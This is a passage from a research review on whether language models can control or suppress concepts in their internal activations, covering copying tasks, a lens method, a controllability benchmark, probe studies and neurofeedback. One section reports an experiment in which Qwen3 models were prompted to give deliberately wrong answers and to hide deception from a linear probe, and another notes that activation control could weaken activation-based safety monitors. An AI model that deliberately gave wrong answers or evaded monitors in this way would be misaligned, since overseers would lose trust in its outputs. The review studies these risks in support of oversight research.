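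Models also differed at the final layer. The concept had faded by then in newer models such as Opus 4.1, but it was still above baseline in the Claude 3 models when they were asked to think about it. Lindsey likens this to a "motor impulse", a slight push towards saying the word.

### Rewards, punishments and control prompts

A model might respond to the wording around "aquariums" without treating it as an instruction. In ordinary text, a word that follows "don't" may simply get a weaker representation. Lindsey checked this with other pairs of prompts, which gave the following results in Opus 4.1:

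| Positive version | Negative version | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| Think about aquariums | Don't think about aquariums | Clear |
| If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded | If you think about aquariums, you will be punished | Very similar |
| If I think about aquariums, you will be rewarded | If I think about aquariums, you will be punished | Much weaker or absent |
| I often think about aquariums | I don't often think about aquariums | Much weaker or absent |
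| There is such a thing as aquariums | There is no such thing as aquariums | Much weaker or absent |

The second and third rows differ only in who does the thinking. If pleasant or unpleasant words near "aquariums" were enough to change the reading, both rows should show the same gap, but they don't. The model apparently distinguishes a condition on its own processing from a condition on the user's thinking.

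The reward and punishment prompts contain no command, so the model has to change its activations in response to a stated consequence. This rules out a mechanism that responds only to "think" and "don't think" as orders. The model could still be complying in a broader sense, because promising a reward is a familiar way of asking for something. The experimenter still names the concept and makes clear which outcome is preferable, so these prompts come no closer to meeting the fifth condition for veto control. The model also only read about a reward and didn't receive one.

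### An explanation that needs no introspection

Lindsey writes that the copying task may not require introspective awareness. By his definition, a model has such awareness if it can accurately describe an internal state and the description depends on that state through some internal recognition of it. In other experiments in his paper, he asks models to report concepts that he injected into their activations, or to say whether they meant a word that he had put into their reply. The copying task requires no report, and the model can do it without checking whether the concept of aquariums is present.

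He suggests a simpler mechanism based on attention. Each earlier token has a key, a vector that helps determine how strongly later tokens draw on it. A circuit in the model could estimate how much attention a word or sentence should get and write that estimate into the keys of its tokens. "Think about aquariums" would get a high value and "don't think about aquariums" a low one. A promised reward or punishment could change the value in the same way.

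A small invented example shows how this would work. Suppose a copied token can draw on three earlier tokens: "aquariums" and two words of the sentence. Each has a match score of 1. Attention turns scores into shares by raising the number *e* (about 2.72) to each score and dividing by the total:

share of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

With equal scores, each token gets a third of the attention. If "think" adds 2 to the score of "aquariums", its share rises to 79%. If "don't think" subtracts 2, its share falls to 6%. The copied token takes in a lot of information about aquariums in the first case and little in the second.

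The share can become very small under this formula but never exactly zero. The mechanism would therefore leave some trace of aquariums under "don't think" even when working normally, so a trace needn't mean that an attempt to suppress the concept failed. The mechanism also sets the level of the concept in advance, without having to detect it.

Lindsey offers this as a possible explanation but didn't trace the circuit. Researchers could test it by blocking attention from the copied tokens to the instruction. If the gap between "think" and "don't think" remained, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete.

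### The same effect in much smaller models

If the effect depended on sophisticated self-monitoring, it should be weak or missing in small models. An informal replication tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from about 270 million to 235 billion parameters (adjustable weights). It used Lindsey's words and sentences but supplied the copied sentence instead of having the models write it, so every model processed exactly the same sentence under both instructions.

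All 14 models, including the smallest, represented the concept above baseline when told to think about it. When they were told not to think about it, the readings were near baseline but often slightly above it. Promises of reward and punishment produced a somewhat smaller gap than direct instructions, and the control prompts produced a much smaller one, as in Claude.

The replication did not clearly reproduce Lindsey's finding that less capable models have a larger gap. To compare models fairly, it divided each concept's gap by how much that gap varied from sentence to sentence, and found no clear trend with size in either Qwen3 or Gemma 3. With only a few models per family, it could have missed a trend. In the Tulu models, the gap shrank after a training stage that teaches a model to favor some answers over others. The difference between older and newer Claude models might likewise come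 from how Anthropic trained them, though one family is weak evidence for that.

The concept faded most clearly by the final layer in the two largest Qwen models the replication tested. But even models that still represented the concept at that layer copied the sentence with high probability under both instructions, so a "motor impulse" of this kind need not be strong enough to change the text. In Qwen3-14B, "mirrors" faded by the last layer and "denim" did not, so it is risky to label a whole model as silent or not.

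The replication paper interprets the result in models with under a billion parameters as favouring something like attention tagging over metacognition. That seems reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. The paper doesn't examine the attention circuits, and a large model could produce the same gap through a different mechanism from a small one.

They also tested whether models could use this control to hide deception. They prompted Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers on purpose to questions about dangerous knowledge, then added prompts meant to lower the score of a linear probe for deception. One of these prompts explicitly asked the model to suppress its deception features. The models kept giving wrong answers, and the probe detected deception about as well as before. A model can drop the concept of aquariums without affecting how it copies a sentence, because the two are unrelated.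 But deceiving the user was part of the task here, which may have made the representation of deception much harder to remove.

### Imagining one object while describing another

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, adapted the test to a vision-language model, which processes pictures as well as text. They showed the model a picture of one object, such as a zebra, and had it write the fixed sentence "This is a photo of a zebra". They also asked it to imagine another object, such as a pizza, told it not to think about that object, or gave no further instruction. They repeated this for 150 objects.

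They measured the imagined object with two kinds of concept vector. The first came from text, as in Lindsey's method. For the second, they averaged the model's activations on a picture of the object and subtracted the average for pictures of all the objects. The figures below show how often "imagine" gave a higher reading than "do not think":

| What the vector stood for | Share of objects with a higher reading under "imagine" |
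|---|---|
| The named object, vector from text | 95–99% |
| The named object, vector from pictures | 85–93% |
| An unrelated object | 35–59% |

The ranges cover different layers, all in the second half of the model. For an unrelated object, chance would give about 50%. The third row therefore shows that "imagine" raises the reading only for the object in the prompt.

The percentages count objects and don't measure the size of the difference, so a tiny difference in the same direction for every object would give 100%. They also compare the two instructions with each other rather than with the no-instruction condition, so a high percentage could come entirely from successful imagining. The result with picture vectors suggests that the instruction affects more than the model's readiness to write the word. However, the picture and text vectors are not independent. At layer 53, the text vector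 closest to an object's picture vector belonged to the same object in 67% of cases, up from 4% at layer 13.

### A lens for words the model might say

Concept vectors only let researchers look for a concept they have already chosen. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead rank every token in the model's vocabulary by how strongly an activation disposes the model to say it. They call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of rates of change.

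Suppose someone nudges the residual stream slightly at one layer and one token. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final residual stream at that token and later ones. For small nudges, the change is roughly proportional to the nudge, and a matrix of rates of change describes the relation. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over many token positions and a thousand stretches of ordinary text:

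J = average of (change in final residual stream / change in residual stream at this layer)

To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by J, which estimates its typical effect on the final residual stream. They then rescale the result and apply W, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token:

word scores = W × rescaled(J × h)

Averaging matters because an activation may lead to a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. Averaging leaves a general disposition to say the word at some point if the occasion arises, though the model may never say it.

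The lens covers only single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as fragments, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also captures only part of what a concept vector contains. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors by Lindsey's method and found that the directions picked out by the lens accounted for a median of 6–7% of each vector's variance. That small part had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one test, they told a model to think of, say, a sport and then swapped in a different one. Swapping only this part of the vector put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

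### Concentrating on something while copying

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting that hung crookedly on a wall. Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top word across a range of layers was "orange". Some layers gave "imagine", "thinking" and "focused", which relate to concentrating. In the last few layers, the top word became the end of "crookedly", the token the model was about to write.

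They also had the model work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same point, the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" first, then "nine" in later layers, then "seven". Attention tagging can't fully account for this, because neither nine nor seven appears in the prompt. The model must have calculated them, and the order of the layers suggests that it did so while copying. Tagging could still explain how the instruction reaches the copied tokens. But "think about X" seems able to start a process as well as keep a word available, and it is at least possible for a model to have an ongoing process that it could stop, though these examples don't test whether it can.

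An instruction to imagine something may have a narrower effect than it seems to. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed a model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python, another programming language. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens. They also trained a probe to tell real Python from other code and removed from it the directions that the lens reads. This probe responded strongly to real Python but hardly at all to the instruction. The model apparently represented the idea of Python without processing the code as Python. An instruction not to think of something could similarly remove the word from the lens while leaving related information elsewhere.

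Wegner predicted that a second task would make it harder for people to suppress a thought. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model two things to hold in mind but asked it to concentrate on both, so their experiment did not test whether a second task weakens suppression in a model. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, hardly interfered with each other. A concept and a calculation rarely appeared at the same token, and the share of trials in which the answer to the calculation reached the lens's top five fell from 95% to 72%.

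### Mentioning, forbidding and calling irrelevant

The think/don't-think comparison leaves open how much of the effect comes from just naming the concept. Gurnee and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt named the target with no instruction attached. They tried five to eight wordings for each kind of prompt. For concepts and arithmetic, the results were as follows:

| Kind of prompt | Example | How often the target appeared in the lens |
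|---|---|---|
| No mention | None | Almost never |
| Mention only | Names the target and asks nothing | On most trials |
| Focus | "Concentrate on X while you write" | Slightly more often than with a mention |
| Don't think | "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as with a mention |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Much less often than with a mention, but not never |

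Compared with no mention, both negative prompts seem to backfire, which Gurnee and colleagues liken to the white-bear effect. But the mention-only condition suggests that naming the target was enough to bring it into the lens. Forbidding the thought neither removed the target nor clearly made it more frequent than mention alone did. White-bear researchers also control for mention, using a comparison group that has heard about the bear.

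Calling the target irrelevant did reduce the target's level below that of a bare mention in every model tested. This is better evidence of downward control than any gap between "think" and "don't think", but the prompt only gives the model information about what the task requires and includes no request to control a thought. A model that attends less to irrelevant words would pass this test without suppressing anything. Lindsey's tagging mechanism would work in much the same way.

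Complete success is hard to achieve under this scoring, because a trial counted as positive if the target was the lens's top word even once, at any layer and any copied token. The choice of readout may also matter. The replication on open models tried similar wordings and found that "ignore" gave no more control than "don't think" when measured by cosine similarity. This could reflect the small overlap between concept vectors and the lens, or a difference between Claude and the open models. Researchers also disagree about the baseline. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) summarises Kowalski and colleagues' results as a return to the level of a concept that nobody mentioned.

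A remaining trace of the concept may even be useful. In a separate test, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model descriptions that implied a country or other item without naming it, such as croissants and the Louvre for France. They then asked the model either to name the item or to name a different one. When they removed the lens direction for "France" from the earlier layers in the range where the lens works, the model could still name France when asked to, but it became about five times as likely to answer "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. The model seems to need a representation of the forbidden answer to avoid giving it, much as Wegner's monitor has to stay sensitive to white bears. This test measured the model's answers, so it doesn't show that suppressing a thought works the same way.

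### "Damn"

The lens also showed words that nobody had asked about. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying the sentence about the painting, the lens showed "damn" as well as "bridge".

They followed this up with 40 concepts and two versions of the model. The base version had learned only to predict text, while the post-trained version had gone through the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. Both copied the sentence perfectly every time, and in both the concept reached the lens's top five on nearly every trial, whatever the instruction. The figures below show how often two other kinds of word did so:

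| Version and instruction | Words beginning with "fail" | "Damn" |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained, don't think | 93% | 82% |
| Base, don't think | 17% | 30% |
| Either version, think | 0% | 0% |

Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as a trace of metacognition, in which the post-trained model detects that it has failed to suppress the thought. If so, it would bear on the second condition for veto control, that the system detects the unwanted process. The model would have detected the thought without stopping it, since the concept was still present.

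The words could also be a response to the instruction itself. The model's training data probably includes many jokes about people who are told not to think of something and then can't help it. Reading the instruction could therefore be enough to activate "damn", whether or not the model is also representing the bridge. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the failure to suppress the thought causes the words. Their data can hardly settle the question, because suppression failed almost every time. Researchers would need prompts on which suppression sometimes succeeds to check whether "damn" appears only after failures.

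## Measuring how far a language model suppresses a concept

Researchers need to know how often and how far a model succeeds in suppressing a concept before they can test whether it notices its failures. In August 2026, Kowalski and colleagues published the Activation Controllability Benchmark, which measures suppression along with other kinds of control over activations. They gave the copying task to 25 open-weight models released between 2024 and 2026, with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. Each model copied 50 neutral sentences, such as "The library closed early because of the heavy snowfall", while following instructions about ten concepts, including bread, volcanoes and denim. They dropped trials in which the copy differed too much from the original, which removed hardly any trials for many models but nearly a third for Olmo 3 7B.

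### Six measures and d-prime

The benchmark combines six measures:

| Measure | Instruction | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Think about bread | A higher reading than with no instruction |
| Suppress | Do not think about bread | A lower reading than with no instruction |
| Dial Rank | Think about bread at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4 | Readings in the right order |
| Temporal Control | Think about bread only at the beginning, middle or end | A higher reading in that part of the sentence |
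| Coverage | Think about bread | A higher reading even on the type of word where the effect is weakest |
| Layer Targeting | Think about bread only at a given layer | A higher reading at that layer than at others |

Each reading is a projection onto the concept vector. Dial Rank is a correlation, and the other five measures use d-prime (d′), an index of how far a signal stands out from noise. For Engage and Suppress, the calculation is:

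d′ = (average with the instruction − average with no instruction) / standard deviation with no instruction

The standard deviation measures how much the projection typically varies from one sentence to another with no instruction. Suppose the projections for bread on three sentences are 16, 20 and 24 with no instruction. The average is 20 and the standard deviation is 4. If "think about bread" raises the average to 60, d′ is (60 − 20)/4, or 10. If "do not think about bread" lowers it to 18, d′ is −0.5. Kowalski and colleagues reverse the sign for Suppress, so the model's Suppress score would be 0.5. A negative Suppress score means that the average projection stayed above its no-instruction level.

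They average d′ over the ten concepts at each layer and report the layer with the best result. These are the scores of four of the 25 models:

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3-Coder 480B | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | 13.96 | 10.93 | 1.38 | 0.74 |
| Suppress | 0.43 | −0.35 | 1.45 | 0.28 |
| Dial Rank | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Temporal Control | 4.82 | 4.97 | 2.32 | −0.22 |
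| Coverage | 3.42 | 2.34 | 0.16 | −0.20 |
| Layer Targeting | 0.027 | 0.005 | −0.012 | −0.007 |
| Overall score | 0.538 | 0.386 | 0.249 | 0.059 |

Llama 3.1 8B raised a concept by about 14 standard deviations and lowered it by less than half of one. If the readings followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen "don't think" reading from Llama would be lower than a randomly chosen no-instruction reading about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For Gemma 4 31B, the best suppressor, the figure would be about 85%. Gemma was much worse at raising a concept. Suppress scores had no clear relation to any other measure across the 25 models, but most Suppress scores were so close to zero that a relation would have been hard to find.

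Comparing d′ between models requires some care because it depends on how much the baseline varies as well as on the effect of the instruction. If the no-instruction reading varies twice as much in one model as in another, the same change in projection gives half the d′.

The overall score runs from 0 for no control to 1 for full control. Kowalski and colleagues convert each measure to a scale on which 0.5 means no control, then multiply the six values, take the sixth root and rescale the result. Only one of the six measures concerns suppression, so a high overall score is weak evidence that a model can suppress a concept. If Llama's Suppress score had been zero, its overall score would have fallen only from 0.54 to 0.50, and it would still have ranked first. Gemma 4 31B had the highest Suppress score but ranked 21st overall.

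The overall score did not rise with model size, and in most families newer models tended to score lower. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that training in step-by-step reasoning may be one reason. They also raise the possibility that newer models control their activations in ways these measures miss.

### Intensity, timing and layers

Most models could adjust how strongly they represented a concept when the instruction gave a number. In Llama 3.1 8B, the readings for intensities 1 to 4 were almost always in the right order. However, Dial Rank doesn't measure the size of the steps between readings, so a model could score well even if its four readings barely differed. Instructions in words worked less reliably. In Mistral Small 3.1 24B, "think intensely" gave a lower reading than "think".

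Models could control when they thought about a concept, but only imprecisely. When the instruction told Gemma 3 27B to think about a concept only at the end of the sentence, the reading climbed steeply in the last third. Instructions to think about it at the beginning, or once in the middle and then stop, had weaker effects. Kowalski and colleagues also tested whether models could start thinking about a concept after the fourth word or stop after the first half of the sentence. The readings rose in roughly the right part of the sentence, but the rise didn't start and stop where the instruction said.

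Switching off is the closest the benchmark comes to testing a veto, which would require ending a thought already under way. But even a perfectly timed stop wouldn't show that the model had detected the concept before dropping it, because the instruction sets the stopping point before the model starts to copy.

No model could confine a concept to a chosen layer. The best Layer Targeting score was 0.054, on a scale where Kowalski and colleagues counted 5 as full control. This is not surprising, because instructions affect activations mainly in the second half of the network, and a later layer can't change what an earlier one has already computed. Models also failed to confine a concept to punctuation or adjectives.

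### Harder tasks and training

Copying a sentence is an easy task, so Kowalski and colleagues tested whether a model can still control its thoughts during a harder one. They gave 800 algebra problems, at five levels of difficulty, to Gemma 3 27B. The model had to differentiate a polynomial and factor the result while thinking about one of 30 concepts. Without an instruction to think about a concept, its accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest. Thinking about a concept did not detectably change its accuracy.

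The researchers measured how much the named concept rose above its no-instruction level, then subtracted the average rise of the other 29 concepts. This difference fell by about 0.026 d′ per level of difficulty (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.043 to +0.011). Their main text describes a slight decline, but by the rule they had set in advance, the experiment gave no evidence that difficulty made control better or worse.

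The algebra task included only instructions to think about a concept, so it did not test whether load weakens suppression. The same is true of the experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues gave a model two things to hold in mind.

Kowalski and colleagues also tracked the overall score through the training of two Olmo models. It was roughly 0.09 to 0.23 early in training on plain text, about 0.38 by the end of that stage, and 0.42 in the finished 7-billion-parameter model and 0.40 in the finished 32-billion-parameter one. Neither model was trained to control its activations. Part of the rise may just reflect better instruction-following. The rise also isn't good evidence that the models got better at suppression, because the finished models scored only 0.14 and −0.01 on Suppress.

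Kowalski and colleagues recommend measuring activation control in every new generation of models, because such control could make safety monitors that read activations less reliable. Models seem to have limited control over their written reasoning too, as Chen and colleagues report in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026).

### Above, at or below the baseline?

If suppression were complete, the reading under "don't think" would be no higher than when nobody mentions the concept. Kowalski and colleagues call any excess over that level a "white-bear" residue. Lindsey found a residue in Claude models, as did Gurnee and colleagues, though Lindsey measured it against unrelated words. In the benchmark, 19 of the 25 models went below the no-instruction level and the other six stayed above it, but the median score was only 0.21.

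Small positive scores may be partly due to chance, because Suppress uses the best layer for each model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instruction has no effect and that chance moves the reading at each of 20 independent layers up or down by about 0.1. The best of the 20 would still score about 0.19 on average. Neighbouring layers tend to move together, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but Kowalski and colleagues warn against treating small scores as significant. The six negative scores are more informative, because in those models the average reading was above the no-instruction level at every recorded layer.

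Cosine and projection can also differ. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, only the projection came back close to baseline, because the activations became shorter. Shortening an activation by a tenth without changing its angle shrinks its projection onto every direction by a tenth, including the directions for volcanoes and bread. A fall in projection from shortening alone would therefore not be a veto, which has to be specific to the forbidden concept.

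Researchers could check this by subtracting the average change in other concepts. Kowalski and colleagues did so in the algebra experiment, but they did not include this correction in the Suppress score. This matters most for Gemma 4 31B, the only model clearly below its baseline. If any extra instruction shortened its activations, that could explain both its high Suppress score and its low Engage score. This explanation is a guess, because they report length and direction separately only for Gemma 3 27B.

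The layer affects both the size of a reading and what a low reading means. In the first half of Gemma 3 27B's layers, even the instruction "think about bread" hardly changes the reading, so a baseline reading under "don't think about bread" doesn't show that the model suppressed anything. A baseline reading is more informative in the second half, where the "think" instruction has a strong effect.

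Across 20 models, both the effect of "think" and the residue under "don't think" were strongest on punctuation and on determiners, such as "the" and "a". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that these tokens have spare capacity, because a model needs to represent less to copy a comma than to copy a noun. A sentence with more commas could therefore produce a larger average residue. The pattern loosely resembles Wegner's tapes, in which thoughts of the bear tended to return in the pauses between sentences.

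Even when a reading is exactly at baseline, naming bread may have strengthened the concept before the model weakened it again, or the prompt may never have affected it. GPT-OSS 120B barely responded to "think", with an Engage score of 0.74, yet its Suppress score of 0.28 was higher than that of most other models. To tell these explanations apart, the benchmark would need prompts that only name bread, like those Gurnee and colleagues used. If those prompts raised the reading and "don't think" prompts did not, that would be good evidence that the instruction had weakened the concept.

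On present evidence, telling a model not to think about a concept leaves that concept near its no-instruction level in most open models when researchers measure it by projection. The concept often stays above that level when they measure it by cosine, or by the lens in Claude models. Nobody has yet shown convincingly that a model can push a concept below its no-instruction level without affecting other concepts.

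### Probes that still find the forbidden concept

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, report much stronger traces of forbidden concepts. They had Llama 3.1 8B write short descriptions, such as one of an arctic environment. Some prompts added "Include white bear in the description" or "Do not mention white bear". The second instruction banned only mentioning the bear, so the model could have obeyed it fully while representing white bears throughout.

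Each of 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, had its own linear probes, trained to tell texts that involved the concept from similar texts that did not. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean greater confidence that the concept was present. Each row shows the layer where banning the concept had the largest effect compared with leaving it out.

| Activations the probe read | Layer | Concept absent | Asked to include it | Told not to mention it | Told not to mention a description of it |
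|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens associated with the concept | 4 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Average over all tokens | 1 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Last token | 3 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

In the first two rows, the probes detected a forbidden concept about as strongly as one the model was supposed to write about. This similarity is less striking if the scores include the prompt, which contains the words "white bear", because any good probe should respond to those words. Ramnauth and Scassellati averaged over all tokens except padding, the filler that makes texts equally long, and they don't say that they left out the prompt.

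Their scores for tokens associated with the concept suggest that they did not. They report 33 sets of activations for a model with 32 layers, so the set they number 0 is presumably the input to the first layer, where each vector depends only on its own token. The average score there was 0.802 whether the prompt asked for the concept or banned it. The researchers had excluded outputs that named the concept when it was banned, so the words that produced this score were most likely in the prompt.

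Reading only the last token avoids some of this problem, and the effect there was much smaller, peaking in the first few layers and then fading. Word order may also have contributed. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, while "Include white bear in the description" has three more words after it. If the last token was the end of the prompt, it was closer to "bear" in the ban than in the request, which could explain why the ban scored higher.

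Ramnauth and Scassellati added an indirect ban, which describes a concept without naming it, to check whether the probes were responding only to the name. One prompt was "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." In Llama, the probe score averaged over layers was 0.14 when the concept was absent, 0.55 with the indirect ban and 0.77 when the prompt asked for the concept. The scores ranked in the same order in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The probes therefore respond to more than the exact name.

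The experiment can't show that the ban keeps the concept active, because a description of a white bear brings white bears to mind almost as reliably as the name does. To show that, the researchers would need to compare the ban with a prompt that contains the same description but bans nothing, and take probe scores only from the tokens the model writes. They also used a ban on an unrelated concept, such as flowers, but they report no probe scores for it.

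The unrelated ban also weakens their finding that forbidden concepts leak into the text. They scored how close each output was in meaning to the forbidden concept. The average was 0.275 with no ban, 0.284 when the prompt banned the concept and 0.299 when it banned something unrelated. The outputs were therefore closer to white bears after a ban on flowers than after a ban on white bears. This is partly because 12% of the outputs under the unrelated ban named the concept, while the researchers had removed such outputs from the direct ban. But 10% of outputs with no ban also named it, and their average was still 0.024 lower than under the unrelated ban. Adding any prohibition may change what the model writes about.

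Because those outputs were removed, the claim that the direct ban eliminated explicit mentions is also less certain. The average for that condition includes only 375 of 408 outputs. If the other 33 were missing because they named the concept, the ban failed on about 8% of trials.

Their attention results are relevant to Lindsey's suggestion that "don't think" makes later tokens attend less to the concept. On average, the model attended slightly less to tokens associated with the concept when the prompt banned it than when it asked for it. However, some attention heads, the separate units within an attention module, attended clearly more. The average fits Lindsey's explanation, but an overall tag on the word wouldn't easily explain why the heads differ.

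Ramnauth and Scassellati found that concepts were usually strongest when the model was asked for them, weaker when it was told to avoid them, and weakest when the prompt did not mention them. This order is consistent with the ban partly working, and they do not claim a full white-bear effect.

### When the forbidden word was likely anyway

Nothing in the copying task suggests bread, so without any instruction the concept is already close to its lowest normal level, and a model can't reduce it much further. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) used prompts that strongly suggested the forbidden word. One asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the capital of France in a single word and told it not to use "Paris". Rana measured the probability of the word rather than a concept in the activations, so the results show control over output but not necessarily over thought.

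Each of the 2,500 prompts was also run without the ban to measure how likely the model was to use the word. The model broke the ban on 5% of attempts when that probability was below 20%, and on 44% when it was 80% or more. Whether a ban appears to work therefore depends partly on how likely the word already was. Similarly, a person might find it harder to suppress a recurring worry than the thought of a white bear.

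The ban sometimes raised the forbidden word's probability. It did so in 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer still contained the word, and in 13% of those where the model avoided it. Rana concludes that naming a word can prompt the model to use it, but that most failures happen because the ban lowers the word's probability too little.

Rana also tested whether the model's attention could explain its failures. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but it also did so in 93% of successes, so this pattern does not distinguish failures from successes. Other explanations of suppression failures need the same check, because a trace of the forbidden concept explains little if it is just as common when suppression works.

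### Distracting text as a mental load

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tried to test the effect of load on nine open models. They gave each model a topic, told it not to mention a particular word and then added as many as 1,024 tokens of distracting text. This text was related to the topic, grammatical filler or a repetition of earlier text. The researchers then measured the probability that the next word would be the forbidden one. They report a rebound in most of the models, strongest after related text and weakest after repetition. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

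Their measure of rebound makes these results hard to interpret. It compares the word's probability after a given amount of text with its probability after the longest texts. Language models tend to repeat words they have just read, so a word could score as a rebound only because the prompt named it recently. In the paper's table, the rebound fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of lengths for every combination of model and type of text except GPT-OSS-20B with repetition, although according to the paper's summary it grows with longer distractors.

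The type of text raises a similar problem. After sentences about cows and pigs, "sheep" becomes a likely next word whether or not the prompt has banned it. Mann and colleagues created matching prompts without the ban, which could separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the text, but they base their main results on the comparison with the longest texts.

Extra text is also an imperfect stand-in for mental load. It puts more words between the ban and the measurement but, unlike the second task in Wegner's theory, doesn't clearly use up anything needed for suppression. A closer test would combine Kowalski's algebra problems with an instruction not to think about a concept, and measure whether the model represents that concept more strongly as the problems get harder.

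*Don't Say It! (2026)* compares several ways of enforcing a ban in Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. In one condition the prompt lists the forbidden words, in another the software blocks them as the model writes, and in a third researchers edit the model's activations to remove the concepts. Only the first condition requires the model to suppress the words itself. A study using either of the other two would measure the effect of an outside intervention, even if none of the forbidden words appeared.

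### Baselines for a sound test

These experiments come to different conclusions partly because they compare "don't think" or "don't mention" with different things. Each comparison deals with a different alternative explanation:

| Comparison | What it measures or rules out | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, concept never mentioned | The resting level of the concept | Kowalski and colleagues; Gurnee and colleagues; Ramnauth and Scassellati; Rana |
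| Same task, concept named with no request | An effect of naming alone | Gurnee and colleagues |
| Same ban on an unrelated concept | An effect of any prohibition | Ramnauth and Scassellati, for attention and text |
| Other concepts on the same trials | A general change in the activations | Lindsey; Kowalski and colleagues, in the algebra task |
| Same distracting text with no ban | An effect of delay or topic | Mann and colleagues, though not for their main results |

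Suppose a model's score for the concept of bread is 20 when the prompt doesn't mention bread, 32 when it merely names bread, and 24 when it includes "don't think about bread". Comparing the last two scores isolates the effect of the instruction, which seems to have removed 8 of the 12 points that naming bread added. Comparing 24 with 20 would make the instruction seem to backfire by 4 points, because that difference also includes the effect of naming bread. If "don't think about volcanoes" also gave a score of 24 in a prompt that names bread, the 8-point reduction would not be specific to the forbidden concept.

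The prompts also have to match in length and in the position of the named word, and the readings should come only from tokens that the model writes. The copying task makes the readings easy to compare because the model writes the same words in every condition. In free descriptions, the model writes different text after each instruction, so a probe may pick up differences in wording rather than in suppression.

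The task should also tend to evoke the concept. A model that never represents bread while copying a sentence about snow has nothing to suppress, just as a participant who doesn't read the red cue has no memory to suppress. Rana's prompts do evoke the concept, but Rana measures the effect in the model's next word. Researchers could combine such prompts with concept vectors by having the model copy a sentence that strongly suggests the forbidden concept without naming it. The reading without an instruction would then be high enough that suppression could clearly lower it.

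## Separating control of activations from choice of words

A model's activations depend on the words it processes, so a model that writes freely can change them just by choosing different words. Suppose researchers ask it to raise a probe's score for pleasant feeling. If it writes "The children laughed all afternoon", the score will probably go up, but the model needs no control over its internal processing to write that sentence. The copying task avoids this problem by keeping the words the same. However, its instruction names the concept, such as bread, and the name alone can be enough to make the model represent it.

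In neurofeedback, researchers show the model a score computed from its own activations and ask it to raise or lower the score, often without naming the concept the score measures.

### Neurofeedback in people

Researchers first used neurofeedback with people and animals. *Experiencing your brain* describes a typical session, in which a computer measures the strength of one brain rhythm through electrodes on the scalp and displays it as a bar. The person tries to move the bar to a set level and learns by trial and error what works. *Closed-loop fMRI at the mesoscopic scale of columns and layers* traces research on controlling the activity of single neurons back to 1969, when Fetz showed that monkeys could learn to do this in the motor cortex. In a later experiment, a monkey learned to control two neurons differently. Researchers have since reported similar results in human brain areas involved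 in vision and memory.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes decoded neurofeedback, in which a pattern classifier computes the score. A person looks at a fixed picture, such as a face, and tries to make a circle on the screen as large as possible. The circle grows when her brain activity more closely matches the pattern the classifier associates with, for example, liking a face. The researchers don't tell her what the circle's size represents. After many trials, they check whether she finds neutral faces more attractive than before.

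A person who succeeds at neurofeedback doesn't necessarily sense what her neurons are doing. If the score measures fear, she might lower it by imagining a friendly spider while looking at a frightening one, and watching the display to see whether the score falls. If she could look away from the picture, she might lower the score without controlling her thoughts at all. A language model might similarly change its score just by writing a different sentence.

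### Labels from a model's own activations

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They used sentences in which someone describes doing, or intending to do, something morally acceptable or unacceptable. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations over all tokens at one layer and projected the average onto a chosen direction. They labeled sentences above the median projection 1 and those below it 0.

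Some of the directions came from linear probes trained to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, so they had a clear meaning. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them from sentence to sentence. Most of these had no obvious meaning.

The model saw up to 256 labelled sentences. The prompt described the label as a score for the activation of the model's "brain" and asked it to work out how the score was calculated. The model then did one of three tasks:

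1. Predict the label of a new sentence.
2. Write a new sentence that imitates one of the labels.
3. Imitate one of the labels while the researchers insert a randomly chosen sentence as its reply.

In the second and third tasks, the model succeeded if the projection was higher when it imitated label 1 than when it imitated label 0. The researchers swapped the labels on some runs so that a response to the digits themselves could not produce the difference.

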